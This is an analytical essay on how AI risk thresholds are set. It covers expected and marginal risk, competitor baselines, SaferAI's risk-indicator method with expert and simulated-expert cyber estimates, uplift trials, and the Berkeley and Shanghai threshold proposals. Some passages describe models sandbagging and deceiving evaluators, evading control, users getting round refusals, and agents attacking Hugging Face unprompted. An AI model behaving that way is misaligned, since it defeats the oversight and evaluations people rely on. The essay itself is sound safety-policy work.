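| Probability of one event | The chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 or more people stays below 1 in 1,000 a year | The model raises that chance by no more than 1 in 10,000 a year |
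| Expected harm | Expected deaths from biological attacks stay below 50 a year | The model adds no more than 5 expected deaths a year |

Quantitative work usually defines risk as expected harm. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating AI risk continuously, defines it as the expected magnitude of harm from a system's behaviour over a stated period. The calculation multiplies the harm of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the products. A developer can therefore combine unlike scenarios into one figure, but very different dangers can produce the same figure. A 1-in-100 chance of 100 deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths both come to one expected death. A limit of five expected deaths a year would permit a yearly chance of one in a billion of killing five billion people. Readers who find that unacceptable want a separate limit on the worst events. But a model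 could stay just below such a limit for each of ten different events and still be very dangerous overall.

Google DeepMind's thresholds for weapons and cyber attack belong in the bottom right-hand cell and lack only the number.

Koessler and her co-authors argue that limits on an increase in risk must be set in absolute amounts. A percentage means little by itself, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They generally prefer to limit the increase where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyber attack. Where AI creates the danger, such as a system escaping human control, the increase equals the total risk because there was no earlier risk to compare it with.

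### What aviation and nuclear power have that AI lacks

In 1988, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set aviation's one-in-a-billion limit on catastrophic failures, and aircraft manufacturers do not choose their own. *Open Problems* reports that Britain's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year (one plant running for one year) "unacceptable" and a risk below 1 in a million "broadly acceptable". Between these figures, which differ by a factor of 100, British safety practice expects the operator to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

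Two risk thresholds would suit AI better than one. A developer whose risk estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten often could not tell whether its model was above or below a single threshold. With two, it might still know that the model was well above the lower one and had to become safer. It would also have to state its uncertainty, which it would be tempted to hide if there were only one threshold.

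These industries can use such small numbers because they can calculate them from larger ones. Suppose an aircraft has three separate hydraulic systems and each fails once in 1,000 flight hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a billion. Engineers can reach that figure without observing a billion flight hours, but they need records of how often each part fails and a sound account of how the parts interact. Nuclear engineers use fault trees, which trace an accident back to its possible causes, and event trees, which follow an initial fault forward to its possible outcomes.

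Data on rare and severe events in frontier AI are sparse or absent, as Ziosi and colleagues note in the same paper, and they see no relevant history to draw on for loss of control. The methods for tracing how a model's abilities lead to harm are young. Multiplying probabilities, as in the hydraulics example, would also be unsafe, because a trick that defeats a model's training to refuse may also defeat the filter behind it. Attackers deliberately look for such tricks, a threat that hydraulic pipes don't face.

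The remaining difference is that a public authority sets the limit. This is the only gap governments could close without scientific advances, because how much risk the public should bear is a political decision. But until risk estimates improve, companies could meet a regulator's limit on paper by choosing convenient assumptions.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a developer has a model that gives real help with a biological weapon. The developer can offer it through a monitored service, with filters and account suspensions for abuse, or publish the weights so that anyone can run it on their own computers. The model gets the same score on a capability test either way, but the risk can differ greatly.

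Suppose 100 people a year try to make a weapon. Each has a 1-in-100,000 chance of success without AI and a 1-in-10,000 chance with a model's full help. If the model's weights are public and all 100 use them, the model adds 100 × (0.0001 − 0.00001) = 0.009 successful attacks a year. If the model is instead offered through a service that stops 95 of the 100 from getting any help, it adds 5 × 0.00009 = 0.00045, a twentieth as much. A limit of 0.001 added attacks a year would therefore allow the service but forbid the open release of the same model. *CENTRY* describes risk as "not an intrinsic scalar property of an AI model considered in isolation".

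These figures are guesses, however, and the conclusion depends on them. If 300 people a year tried instead of 100, the service would add 0.00135 attacks and also exceed the limit. The ranking of the two releases is much more reliable than the verdict on either, because it would hold across a wide range of assumptions.

A capability threshold can deal with open-weight models if it triggers safeguards that only a monitored service can provide, since the developer of an open-weight model could not meet them. But the rule would then have to take account of the method of release, which is a judgement about risk. It would also have to allow for what happens after publication. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) illustrates this with the release of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Better reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can still talk the model out of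 its refusals, and further training by others can weaken its protections again. A capability or risk test on the day of release therefore measures a model that others can later change.

The other hard case is a weaker model whose safeguards fail. Suppose a second model raises an attacker's chance of success only to 1 in 20,000, but its filter is useless, so all 100 attackers get its help. It would add 100 × (0.00005 − 0.00001) = 0.004 attacks a year, almost nine times as many as the strong model above when offered through the service that blocks 95 of 100 attackers. A capability threshold set between the two models would require safeguards for the stronger one and none for the weaker one.

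Here the capability threshold gives the wrong answer. The risk threshold gives the right one only if somebody knew in advance that the filter would fail. Before release, the second developer would probably have estimated that its filter stopped most attackers, and its model would have passed. The practical remedy is to also require evidence of working safeguards for models somewhat below the main threshold, and to keep measuring after release. More developers would then have to pay for tests, which is easier to justify for weapons, where a single failure could kill many people, than for harms that a company could notice and correct.

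Capability is an even worse guide to harms that grow with the number of users. A chatbot doesn't have to be very capable to give bad health advice, and it does more damage with a hundred million users than with a thousand.

Koessler and her co-authors are therefore right that developers should test capabilities to decide when safeguards are needed. But a standard that relied only on these tests would ignore how a developer releases its model and whether the safeguards hold, and those two factors decided the outcome in both cases.

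### Marginal risk

Both calculations subtracted the attacks that would have happened without the model. The difference is marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a chosen baseline. The choice of baseline can determine whether a model passes.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list four baselines in use or under discussion for comparing a developer's model: human performance, the world at an earlier date, the developer's own previous model and a competitor's model. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish two kinds. A "pre-AI" baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by assuming only the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers do not consistently say which kind they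 use.

A developer can use evidence to build a pre-AI baseline for a danger that existed before AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates each step of a scenario without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports, and a specialist in the field reviews the estimates. It then adds the model's help. Measured against a post-AI baseline, the same model can look almost harmless because other models already give similar help.

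The effect of a limit on added risk can depend heavily on its baseline. Suppose that the chance of some catastrophe was 1% a year before AI, that each new model adds half a percentage point, and that a rule permits any release that adds no more than one point. If the baseline is the risk with the models already on the market, every release passes, and after ten releases the chance is 6% a year. If the baseline is the risk before AI, the first two releases use up the whole allowance and the third fails.

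Each release then raises the baseline for judging the next, which *Open Problems* compares to a "boiling frog" that does not notice the water slowly heating. The effect is worse if the rule limits the percentage increase. If each release could raise the existing risk by a fifth, ten releases could multiply it about six times. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, warns of exponential growth for this reason. It suggests comparing a new language model with other available ones to measure what a single release adds, but it calls a policy of judging each open-weight release against the last one a "slippery slope". Published weights cannot be recalled, so every such release stays in the baseline.

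### When the baseline is a competitor

The companies' thresholds mostly use fixed baselines, such as the tools available in 2021 for OpenAI's biology threshold. But their frameworks contain clauses that reintroduce a moving baseline. Williams and colleagues found that in October 2025 at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to their competitors' models.

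OpenAI's clause was the most careful of them. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Meta's clause was the least careful. Its critical threshold applied only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model", which could be almost impossible to show if a rival had a model of similar ability. Google DeepMind allowed itself to adjust its security if public models of similar ability had weaker protection. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind a lower score for risk tolerance because its framework let it justify a deployment by how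 little risk the deployment added relative to competitors.

The clauses are based on the idea that a safeguard achieves little when an attacker can turn to an equally capable unprotected model. Williams and colleagues grant that this is intuitive, but say it holds only if attackers know about the unprotected model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. They doubt the first two conditions and consider the third unlikely, because models have different strengths. The company must also know the abilities and safeguards of its rival's model, and developers already have trouble measuring those of their own models.

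The reasoning fails more clearly for accidents. If one model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster by escaping control, a second model with the same independent chance raises the total to about 2%, because the risk from the first model does not reduce the risk from the second.

A competitor baseline, which counts only the risk a developer adds to what its competitors already pose, understates each company's responsibility most when the industry is most dangerous. A commenter on the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* proposed a case with three developers and an independent probability of 80% for each. If that is the chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. Without one of the three, it would be 1 − 0.2², or 96%. Each developer can therefore correctly claim to add only 3.2 percentage points. The three claims sum to 9.6 points, although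 the total risk is 99.2%. If each developer's chance were 1%, the claims would sum to almost the total risk.

Koessler and her co-authors pointed out a related problem in 2024. If a company may count the risk it expects from future competitors, every company can justify behaving recklessly by saying the others will.

Anthropic has given the best argument on the other side. Its earlier policy promised to reduce the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Version 3.4 of the policy explains that the company gave this up because, if one developer paused to put protections in place and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the cautious developer would lose its chance to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened.

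Williams and colleagues fear that the least responsible company will set the standard for the others, while Anthropic fears that it will set the pace of development. Both fears are reasonable, but they lead to opposite rules for a company acting alone. A rule that binds every competitor would remove the conflict, and Anthropic says it would probably be best for outside bodies to judge all the relevant developers. Without such a rule, a company that refuses to match its weakest rival may lose business. The public has no such reason to accept a falling standard, and a standards committee should not allow one.

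### The defence of marginal risk

None of this shows that marginal risk is a bad idea in itself. Its defenders have a good case that a release decision should depend on what the release will change. If a dangerous recipe is in every university library, keeping a model from repeating it takes something away from users without making anyone safer.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, apply this to models with published weights. Openness brings benefits, in their view, including more innovation and competition and a wider spread of decision-making power, so a ban needs evidence of harm beyond what closed models or older technology already permit. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting convened at Columbia University, sets out the six steps of their method:

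1. specify the threat
2. analyse the risk that exists without open models
3. analyse the existing defences
4. give evidence of what the weights add
5. judge how hard that addition is to defend against
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions

Applying the steps reveals weak arguments on both sides. Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier studies of misuse often disagreed because they covered different steps and made different assumptions. They also found too little research to assess marginal risk well for threats such as cyber attacks and biological weapons. The evidence therefore didn't support confident claims that open models are dangerous or that they add no risk. Those studies are now more than two years old, and models have improved so much that any 2024 study with a low estimate of risk needs repeating.

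A second defence is that marginal risk is easier to measure than absolute risk. Williams and colleagues criticise competitor baselines but call the general approach sensible. Catastrophes are rare and depend on context, so their absolute probability is hard to estimate, whereas an experiment can measure how much a model helps novices. This defence is convincing for misuse but weak for loss of control, where there is no earlier level of risk to subtract.

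Defenders can also point to European transport regulation, which uses a principle known by the French abbreviation GAMAB, "globally at least as good". Under it, a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But this precedent supports a stricter rule than the one AI companies have written. GAMAB permits no increase in risk, while the companies' clauses permit small increases and let them accumulate. Williams and colleagues add that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

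The defence therefore works only if the baseline is fixed rather than moving with the market. Alaga and Chen ask developers to state which kind of baseline they use and to prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum has also warned of "risk creep". A standard could require each developer to name a baseline date, report the increase in risk in absolute terms and keep the same date for its next model.

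A fixed date becomes harder to use as a baseline as time passes. By 2030, researchers who want to measure what a model adds to the tools of 2021 may struggle to find novices with no experience of AI, or a search engine that doesn't use it. They would then have to rely on older studies and estimates. Even so, a rough comparison with a fixed date is more useful to a regulator than an exact comparison with last month's model.

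The total risk from all developers also needs monitoring, since ten companies could each stay within a fixed limit and together exceed what the public would accept. According to GovAI, Anthropic's 2026 policy has it publish a report every three to six months that assesses both overall and marginal risk. One developer's assessment of overall risk is a start, but it is limited by what that developer can learn about its rivals, which have commercial reasons to share little.

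## How is a risk tolerance turned into a test?

A risk tolerance is the total amount of risk that a decision-maker is prepared to accept, such as $40 million of added damage a year. Developers can't test a model for that damage, but they can count how many hacking exercises it solves and how often testers get past its filters. Before the tolerance can affect a release, somebody has to work out which test results would keep the risk within it. SaferAI, a non-profit that researches AI risk management, has published a method for doing this and tried part of it on cyber attacks.

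### Pairing a danger with a safeguard

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each developer start from an explicit risk tolerance, stated as the probability of a given amount of harm over a given period. If the harm is hard to quantify, the developer can instead limit the yearly probability of a described event, such as serious damage to critical infrastructure. Under the proposal, regulators would set the tolerance, and developers would write down their own until regulators do.

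The developer then builds a risk model, which traces step by step how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm and estimates how likely each step is. The developer uses the risk model to set paired thresholds for two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a proxy for the danger, usually a score on a set of test tasks. A key control indicator (KCI) measures how well a safeguard works, for instance how often users can trick the model into giving forbidden help. When the KRI passes its threshold, the KCI must reach the paired threshold, and if it can't, the developer halts development until it can.

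Campos and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical rule based on Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from hacking competitions. If a model solves 60% of them, its developer must protect the weights to the third level of a security scale published by RAND, a US research institute. The rule is meant to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. By October 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was already solving between 55% and 60% of the exercises.

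Choosing any two of the tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold fixes the third. In principle, a developer with a strict tolerance can either stop at a less capable model or build better safeguards. But Campos and colleagues write that few safeguards exist against the worst harms, so in practice the developer mostly has to limit capability. Above some level of capability, tests can no longer show that a model is harmless, and the developer needs positive evidence that the model won't cause the harm it is capable of. As of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated a way to provide such evidence with high confidence.

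Most of this work can happen before the final training run, when the people choosing the thresholds are not yet under pressure to launch. The developer can forecast the model's scores from the known relationship between computing power and performance, and prepare the safeguards those scores would require. After release, the developer keeps measuring and watches for changes outside the company, such as criminals using language models more.

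The test depends on the risk model to match scores with safeguards. Campos and colleagues concede that existing methods can't rigorously show that a given KCI threshold keeps the risk below the tolerance.

### A worked example

The arithmetic is simple if somebody supplies the inputs. For one kind of attack:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose criminals attempt an attack 1,000 times a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $5 million. Expected harm is 1,000 × 0.01 × $5 million, or $50 million a year. With a new model's help, 3% of attempts succeed and expected harm rises to $150 million, so the model adds $100 million a year in expected harm.

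Suppose a regulator tolerates $200 million a year of added damage from all cyber attacks and allots a fifth of that, $40 million, to this kind of attack. Each percentage point increase in attackers' success rate adds $50 million in annual damage, so the rate can rise by at most 0.8 points, to 1.8%. The KRI threshold should be the test score of a model that would raise attackers' success rate to 1.8%.

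If a model would raise the risk to 3%, its developer needs safeguards that remove 60% of the added harm. The developer could do this by keeping 60% of the attackers from getting the model's help, and that share becomes the key control indicator (KCI) threshold.

Changing one input moves both thresholds a long way:

| Change to the example | Added harm if 3% succeed | Highest success rate allowed | Share of added harm that safeguards must remove |
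|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | 1.8% | 60% |
| Each success costs $2.5 million | $50 million | 2.6% | 20% |
| 2,000 attempts a year, with or without the model | $200 million | 1.4% | 80% |
| The model itself raises attempts from 1,000 to 2,000 | $250 million | 0.9% | 84% |

In the last row, the permitted success rate is lower than the rate without AI. The extra 1,000 attempts would add $50 million even if the model didn't make any single attempt more likely to succeed. A developer that tested only how much its model improves an attacker's chances on each attempt would miss this increase.

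The safeguard's threshold is also easy to misjudge. Suppose a filter blocks 95% of forbidden requests in testing. An attacker who tries 20 times, with the same independent chance each time, has about a 64% chance of getting through (1 − 0.95²⁰). If every attacker were that persistent, the filter would remove only 36% of the added harm. Closing an account after five blocked requests would cut the attacker's chance to about 23%, provided they couldn't open another. A KCI should therefore measure whether a determined attacker eventually gets help, rather than the share of individual requests the filter blocks.

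### Where the estimates come from

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which SaferAI published in December 2025, sets out six steps for estimating the inputs.

The researchers begin by choosing scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and an attack. For cyber attacks, their categories allow 560 combinations. They keep a few that are plausible and historically common, and in which a model would make a difference.

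In the second step they break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage from a completed attack. They estimate attackers and attempts separately because AI can affect them for different reasons. An easier attack may tempt more people to try it, while a faster one lets each attacker try more often. Smaller stages are easier to match with a test, but splitting them too finely may leave out routes that an expert would have allowed for in a broader estimate, and experts may picture different routes when they estimate the parts.

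The third step is to estimate the baseline without AI. To test whether a specialist's review of the baseline catches mistakes, the researchers gave one specialist twelve probabilities to check, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This test involved only one reviewer, but it takes little effort and a standard could require it.

Next they choose the key risk indicators (KRIs), mainly benchmarks, which cost little to run on every new model. They reject any benchmark on which the best models already score near the maximum, because a more dangerous model would score about the same.

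The fifth step estimates how benchmark performance translates into success in a real attack. The researchers show experts a benchmark task and ask them to imagine a model for which this is the hardest task it can solve more than nine times in ten. The experts then estimate how likely an attacker with full access to that model would be to complete a given stage of an attack. The researchers repeat this for about five tasks of rising difficulty and use the answers to plot attack success against benchmark performance.

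The experts first answer alone, then discuss their answers as a group and revise them. For every question they give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. A single scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

In the last step, a computer combines the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. It draws a value for each input from the range one expert gave, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times with different draws and experts. The result is a spread of possible values for the expected harm.

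### What happened when researchers tried it

In an earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked security experts about one stage of an attack on a large company, in which a criminal group has to create and install malicious software. They told the experts that the group would succeed 25% of the time without a language model. The experts estimated that models of that time would raise this to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest Cybench tasks would raise it to 40–65%. The experts disagreed widely, only seven of them answered every question, and the researchers discarded two experts' answers because they had misread the question.

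In December, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) published the full application, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine scenarios, ranging from fraudulent emails sent by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Others cover data theft, sabotage of infrastructure, and ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment. The researchers measured all harm in dollars.

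Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small companies. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make 50 sets of estimates, covering ten inputs at five levels of model ability, and then do a second round.

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as each of five invented security specialists, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values. The researchers also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare their answers with those of the human experts.

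With the best models of October 2025, expected harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and it was higher still for a model that could solve every benchmark task. The largest increase from existing models was in fraudulent email, where the simulated experts cited help with personalising messages and researching victims. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. None of the four inputs (attackers, attempts, success rate and damage) accounted for most of the increase in every scenario. If that is right, a threshold on one ability would track the risk in some scenarios but not others.

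Expected harm fell in two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and state espionage. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers, which may be right. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. Removing a long upper tail lowers the average even if nobody thinks the typical attack is less harmful, so at least part of the fall comes from the method.

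The ransomware comparison is the most useful result for anyone who hopes to use this method cheaply. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70%. These differences multiply, so if the simulated experts were 60% lower on attackers, attempts and damage, their total would be 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about a sixteenth of the human figure. The human experts did estimate a much larger increase in total risk, in some places more than ten times the simulated figure.

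Murray and colleagues therefore suspect that the simulated experts, whose estimates are used in eight of the nine scenarios, systematically underestimate the total. The simulated experts also sometimes assigned less risk to a model that could solve a harder task, which makes no sense if the model can solve the easier ones too. Simulated panels need much more checking against people before a standard relies on them. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which proposes a framework for evaluating such panels, cites an earlier study in which language models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with human ratings.

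Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The models they call state of the art are also about a year old, and OpenAI has since classed one of its own as Critical for cyber attack. They also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the model. That was reasonable in 2025, when determined users could get round most safeguards, but it means the study has no factor for safeguards and so can't produce a pair of KRI and KCI thresholds. The study also doesn't account for defenders who start using AI.

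### From a benchmark score to a real attack

The weakest part of the method is the curve that links test scores to attackers' success. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objectively verifiable data connect the two.

In the worked example, suppose experts think that each percentage point on a benchmark raises attackers' success by 0.02 percentage points. A model that scores 40% then raises success from 1% to 1.8%, and the KRI threshold is 40%. If the true effect is half as large, the threshold should be 80%, and if it is twice as large, 20%. The human and simulated experts differed by far more than a factor of two.

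Large errors are likely. Benchmark exercises are self-contained, whereas a real attacker faces defenders who notice and respond. Neither benchmark in the study tests the ability to deceive people, so the experts had to infer it from hacking skill. Tasks that are harder for people also aren't always harder for models, so "the hardest task it can solve" is an imprecise description of a model.

Some of the human experts' answers were odd too. One gave a figure a third the size of the baseline that AI was supposed to improve on, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. Some gave wide ranges when they were far from the group's average, as one would hope, but others barely adjusted theirs.

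Underestimating a model's ability would also affect every scenario at once. If testers fail to draw out the model's full ability, or if the model deliberately underperforms, its score is too low, and so is every estimate based on that score. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* predicts that, once researchers include this possibility, it will outweigh every other source of uncertainty. Better expert panels would not help, because the experts would still be basing their estimates on a score that understates the model's ability.

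### What trials and incidents can add

Uplift trials, which compare people who have a model's help with people who don't, can replace some of the guesswork.

Trials of a whole attack are rarely practical, because success is rare. A trial would need about 3,400 people in each group to distinguish a success rate of 1.8% from one of 1% by the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm). A single stage is easier to test. In the pilot by Murray and colleagues, the experts thought existing models might raise success at one stage from 25% to as much as 35%, and a trial could detect that increase with about 330 people in each group. A trial with 50 in each group would miss it about four times in five, so a developer that reports "no significant uplift" from a small trial hasn't shown that its model is below the threshold.

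A trial result still has to be turned into an estimate of risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes work by Luca Righetti and John Halstead that does this for hypothetical results. For example, they estimate how much more likely an epidemic started by a lone attacker would become if the share of science undergraduates who can make a dangerous pathogen rose by ten percentage points.

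Trials are expensive, and newer models soon overtake the one tested. Nobody can run a realistic trial with a state's best spies. For these reasons SaferAI's studies relied on benchmarks, but its researchers hope to publish predictions of trial results in advance and then measure how accurate the predictions were. That seems the best use of trials for setting thresholds. A few large trials could correct the curve that relates benchmark scores to success, and developers could then apply it to each new model with cheap benchmarks.

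Incident data can supply inputs that no trial measures, namely how many people attack, how often, and what the attacks cost. In 2025 Mikel Rodriguez and colleagues used more than 12,000 real cases of AI use in cyber attacks to choose representative scenarios. They then identified the stages that take most of an attacker's effort and estimated how much AI reduces that effort. But the records are incomplete. Victims often keep quiet to protect their reputation, and attackers seldom reveal their failures, so a success rate is hard to calculate. SaferAI's researchers judged in late 2025 that reports of AI-specific incidents were too scarce for quantitative use.

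Incidents can show that a risk model is wrong. In one of SaferAI's scenarios, ransomware attempts per attacker rise substantially once models can solve all of BountyBench, a benchmark built from 40 real software vulnerabilities. The researchers expect the rise to be large enough for security companies to see, so if those companies see nothing, the estimate needs revising. It is harder to confirm the estimate from a rise in attacks, because models and attacks both change from month to month and the rise could have other causes. The lack of biological weapons attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on that risk so far, but it is weak evidence about models that don't exist yet.

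None of the nine scenarios covers the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which OpenAI's agents carried out without a criminal's instructions. All nine assume a human attacker who uses AI. SaferAI's researchers had acknowledged in December 2025 that their selection favoured familiar kinds of attack, but they thought this acceptable for the next twelve months because new kinds were probably a small part of the risk. A single incident doesn't show how much of the total risk such attacks account for. Still, a regulator that divides its whole tolerance among the listed scenarios leaves no room for unlisted ones. If the regulator in the example held back a quarter of its $200 million for them, the share for the example's scenario would drop to $30 million and the permitted success rate to 1.6%.

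### The case for uncertain numbers

SaferAI's researchers argue that leaving out the numbers only hides the guess, because a developer that releases a model behind a certain filter has already decided that the remaining risk is acceptable. If the guess is published, someone who thinks 1,000 attempts a year is far too low can substitute another figure and check whether the conclusion still holds.

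Numerical forecasts are also easier to test than verbal ones. A forecast that AI will multiply losses tenfold is wrong if losses stay flat, but almost any outcome could fit a forecast of "significant" losses. When experts disagree, a risk model shows whether they disagree about the number of attackers, their chances of success or the damage, so researchers know what to study next.

These arguments justify publishing estimates, but they don't establish that the estimates are good enough to decide whether a model may be released. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) draw on a workshop with 22 experts and find no consensus on what state-of-the-art risk modelling for AI involves. They also doubt that methods from nuclear power suit systems whose failures nobody can list in advance. Several SaferAI researchers co-wrote the paper, so the doubts come partly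 from people who want the approach to succeed.

For now, the estimates are more reliable for ranking risks than for measuring them. Developers can use them to decide which scenario needs a safeguard first, or which missing test would reduce the uncertainty most. The estimates could also support a release decision when the estimated harm is a hundred times above or below the tolerance, but not when it is close. Some researchers therefore prefer to report risk in bands that each cover about a factor of ten, to avoid suggesting more precision than the evidence allows. SaferAI's researchers say their method probably understates total losses where rare, enormous ones dominate, as they may in cyber attacks, and they recommend modelling the rare losses separately.

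A standard that used such estimates would also have to state how sure a developer must be. Suppose the best guess for a model's added harm is $30 million a year, below the limit of $40 million, but the experts see a one-in-five chance that the true figure exceeds $100 million. The model would pass if the standard used only the best guess, but fail if the developer had to be 90% confident of staying within the limit. A confidence requirement is stricter, but it gives developers a reason to pay for large trials and better data, which could narrow the range enough for a safe model to pass.

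## Which thresholds have independent researchers proposed?

SaferAI's method identifies which test results would keep a model within a risk tolerance, but someone still has to choose the tolerance. By July 2025, researchers in Berkeley, Shanghai, Oxford, London and Brussels had published ideas about where to set thresholds and who should set them.

### The Berkeley thresholds

The longest list is in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, by five researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. It covers eight kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attack; models that act without human oversight; persuasion; deception; toxic content; discrimination; and economic disruption. A draft from November 2024 covered only misuse of dangerous capabilities. After workshops with people from government, companies, universities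 and civil society, the researchers added harms that build up gradually, such as discrimination and job losses.

A model crosses their weapons threshold if it is "substantially more useful" to someone planning or carrying out an attack than internet archives, scientific papers and technical manuals are. The researchers based the threshold on usefulness because nobody can reliably estimate the probability of such an attack, whereas an uplift trial can measure how much a model helps.

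The word "substantially" sets the threshold above gains that are merely detectable. A 10% gain in the accuracy of people's answers might be detectable, but the researchers wouldn't call it intolerable. If every detectable gain counted, developers would have a reason to avoid sensitive tests. The researchers also put the threshold below "severe" help, because estimates and safeguards may both turn out worse than expected. They concede that novices' access to weapons knowledge might be tolerable if novices had almost no chance of getting the materials, but without a reliable estimate of that chance, they don't assume it is that low.

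For some thresholds, the Berkeley researchers would also ignore a model's safeguards, since users can often get round them or remove them by further training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites research in which further training on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods of making a model forget dangerous knowledge. For models with published weights, the Berkeley researchers suggest a threshold such as halfway to the level of a human expert. They would also set a firm limit earlier for biological and similar weapons than for hacking, because physical defences usually cost more and take longer than software patches.

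If a trial's best estimate is below the threshold but the upper end of its plausible range is above it, the researchers propose that the developer run a larger trial.

The Berkeley weapons threshold is stricter than Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, which a model crosses only if it can stand in for a rare specialist. Mythos 5, which Anthropic judged to be below its own threshold, would probably have crossed the Berkeley one. It is less clear what Anthropic would then have had to do. The Berkeley researchers say that no benefit could justify an intolerable risk, but they also write that some of their thresholds should trigger stronger risk management and not an immediate halt. These positions are consistent only because the researchers set the thresholds below the level they consider intolerable. A company under pressure to launch could easily decide that crossing a threshold requires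 only stronger risk management.

A model crosses their deception threshold when it can "substantially and persistently" deceive its evaluators about its capabilities or safety. They reason from a scenario in which a model recognises that it is being tested, does badly on purpose in the weapons tests and convinces people that it is harmless. Its developer then releases it widely, and it helps a terrorist. Once a model can deceive evaluators this way, its results on every other threshold are worthless, so a developer would need to establish whether it can before trusting them. But a sufficiently good deceiver would also pass the deception test, and the researchers acknowledge that even further training meant to bring out hidden abilities can fail. A usable threshold would therefore have to be set well before a model fully has this ability, which is also their advice on self-replication.

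The thresholds for slower harms are much harder to use. A system crosses the economic disruption threshold if it can displace a substantial number of jobs without adequate remedies, leaving large groups with no means to subsist. No developer could check that before release, and the outcome depends as much on welfare policy as on the model. The researchers come close to a numerical threshold for discrimination by noting that a ratio of 0.8 to 1.2 between groups' outcomes usually indicates little disparity. Other thresholds contain blanks, such as a model speeding up machine-learning research "by y%", which the researchers expect regulators and developers to fill in.

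### Warnings before the limit

Chinese researchers have focused more on warning thresholds that come before a limit. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a paper from Shanghai, proposed a "yellow line" to extend policies such as Anthropic's. Models would need only basic testing until they crossed the line, and more rigorous assurance after that. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit, and Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, included the idea in their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which they offered as an example for other developers.

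The framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Red lines mark unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines are early-warning indicators. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), a model that approaches a yellow line needs stronger protection and more oversight before work proceeds, and crossing a red line can lead to limits on its development or release. One of the biological red lines is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". Developers test for this risk with benchmarks such as WMDP-Bio, a set of questions on hazardous biology, and LAB-Bench, which covers laboratory research.

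Taken literally, that red line is too broad, since a good library also lowers barriers. In practice, the thresholds must rely mainly on the test scores behind the yellow line. The Berkeley researchers consider benchmarks a cheap but inaccurate first check, and recommend that experts probe any model with a worrying score.

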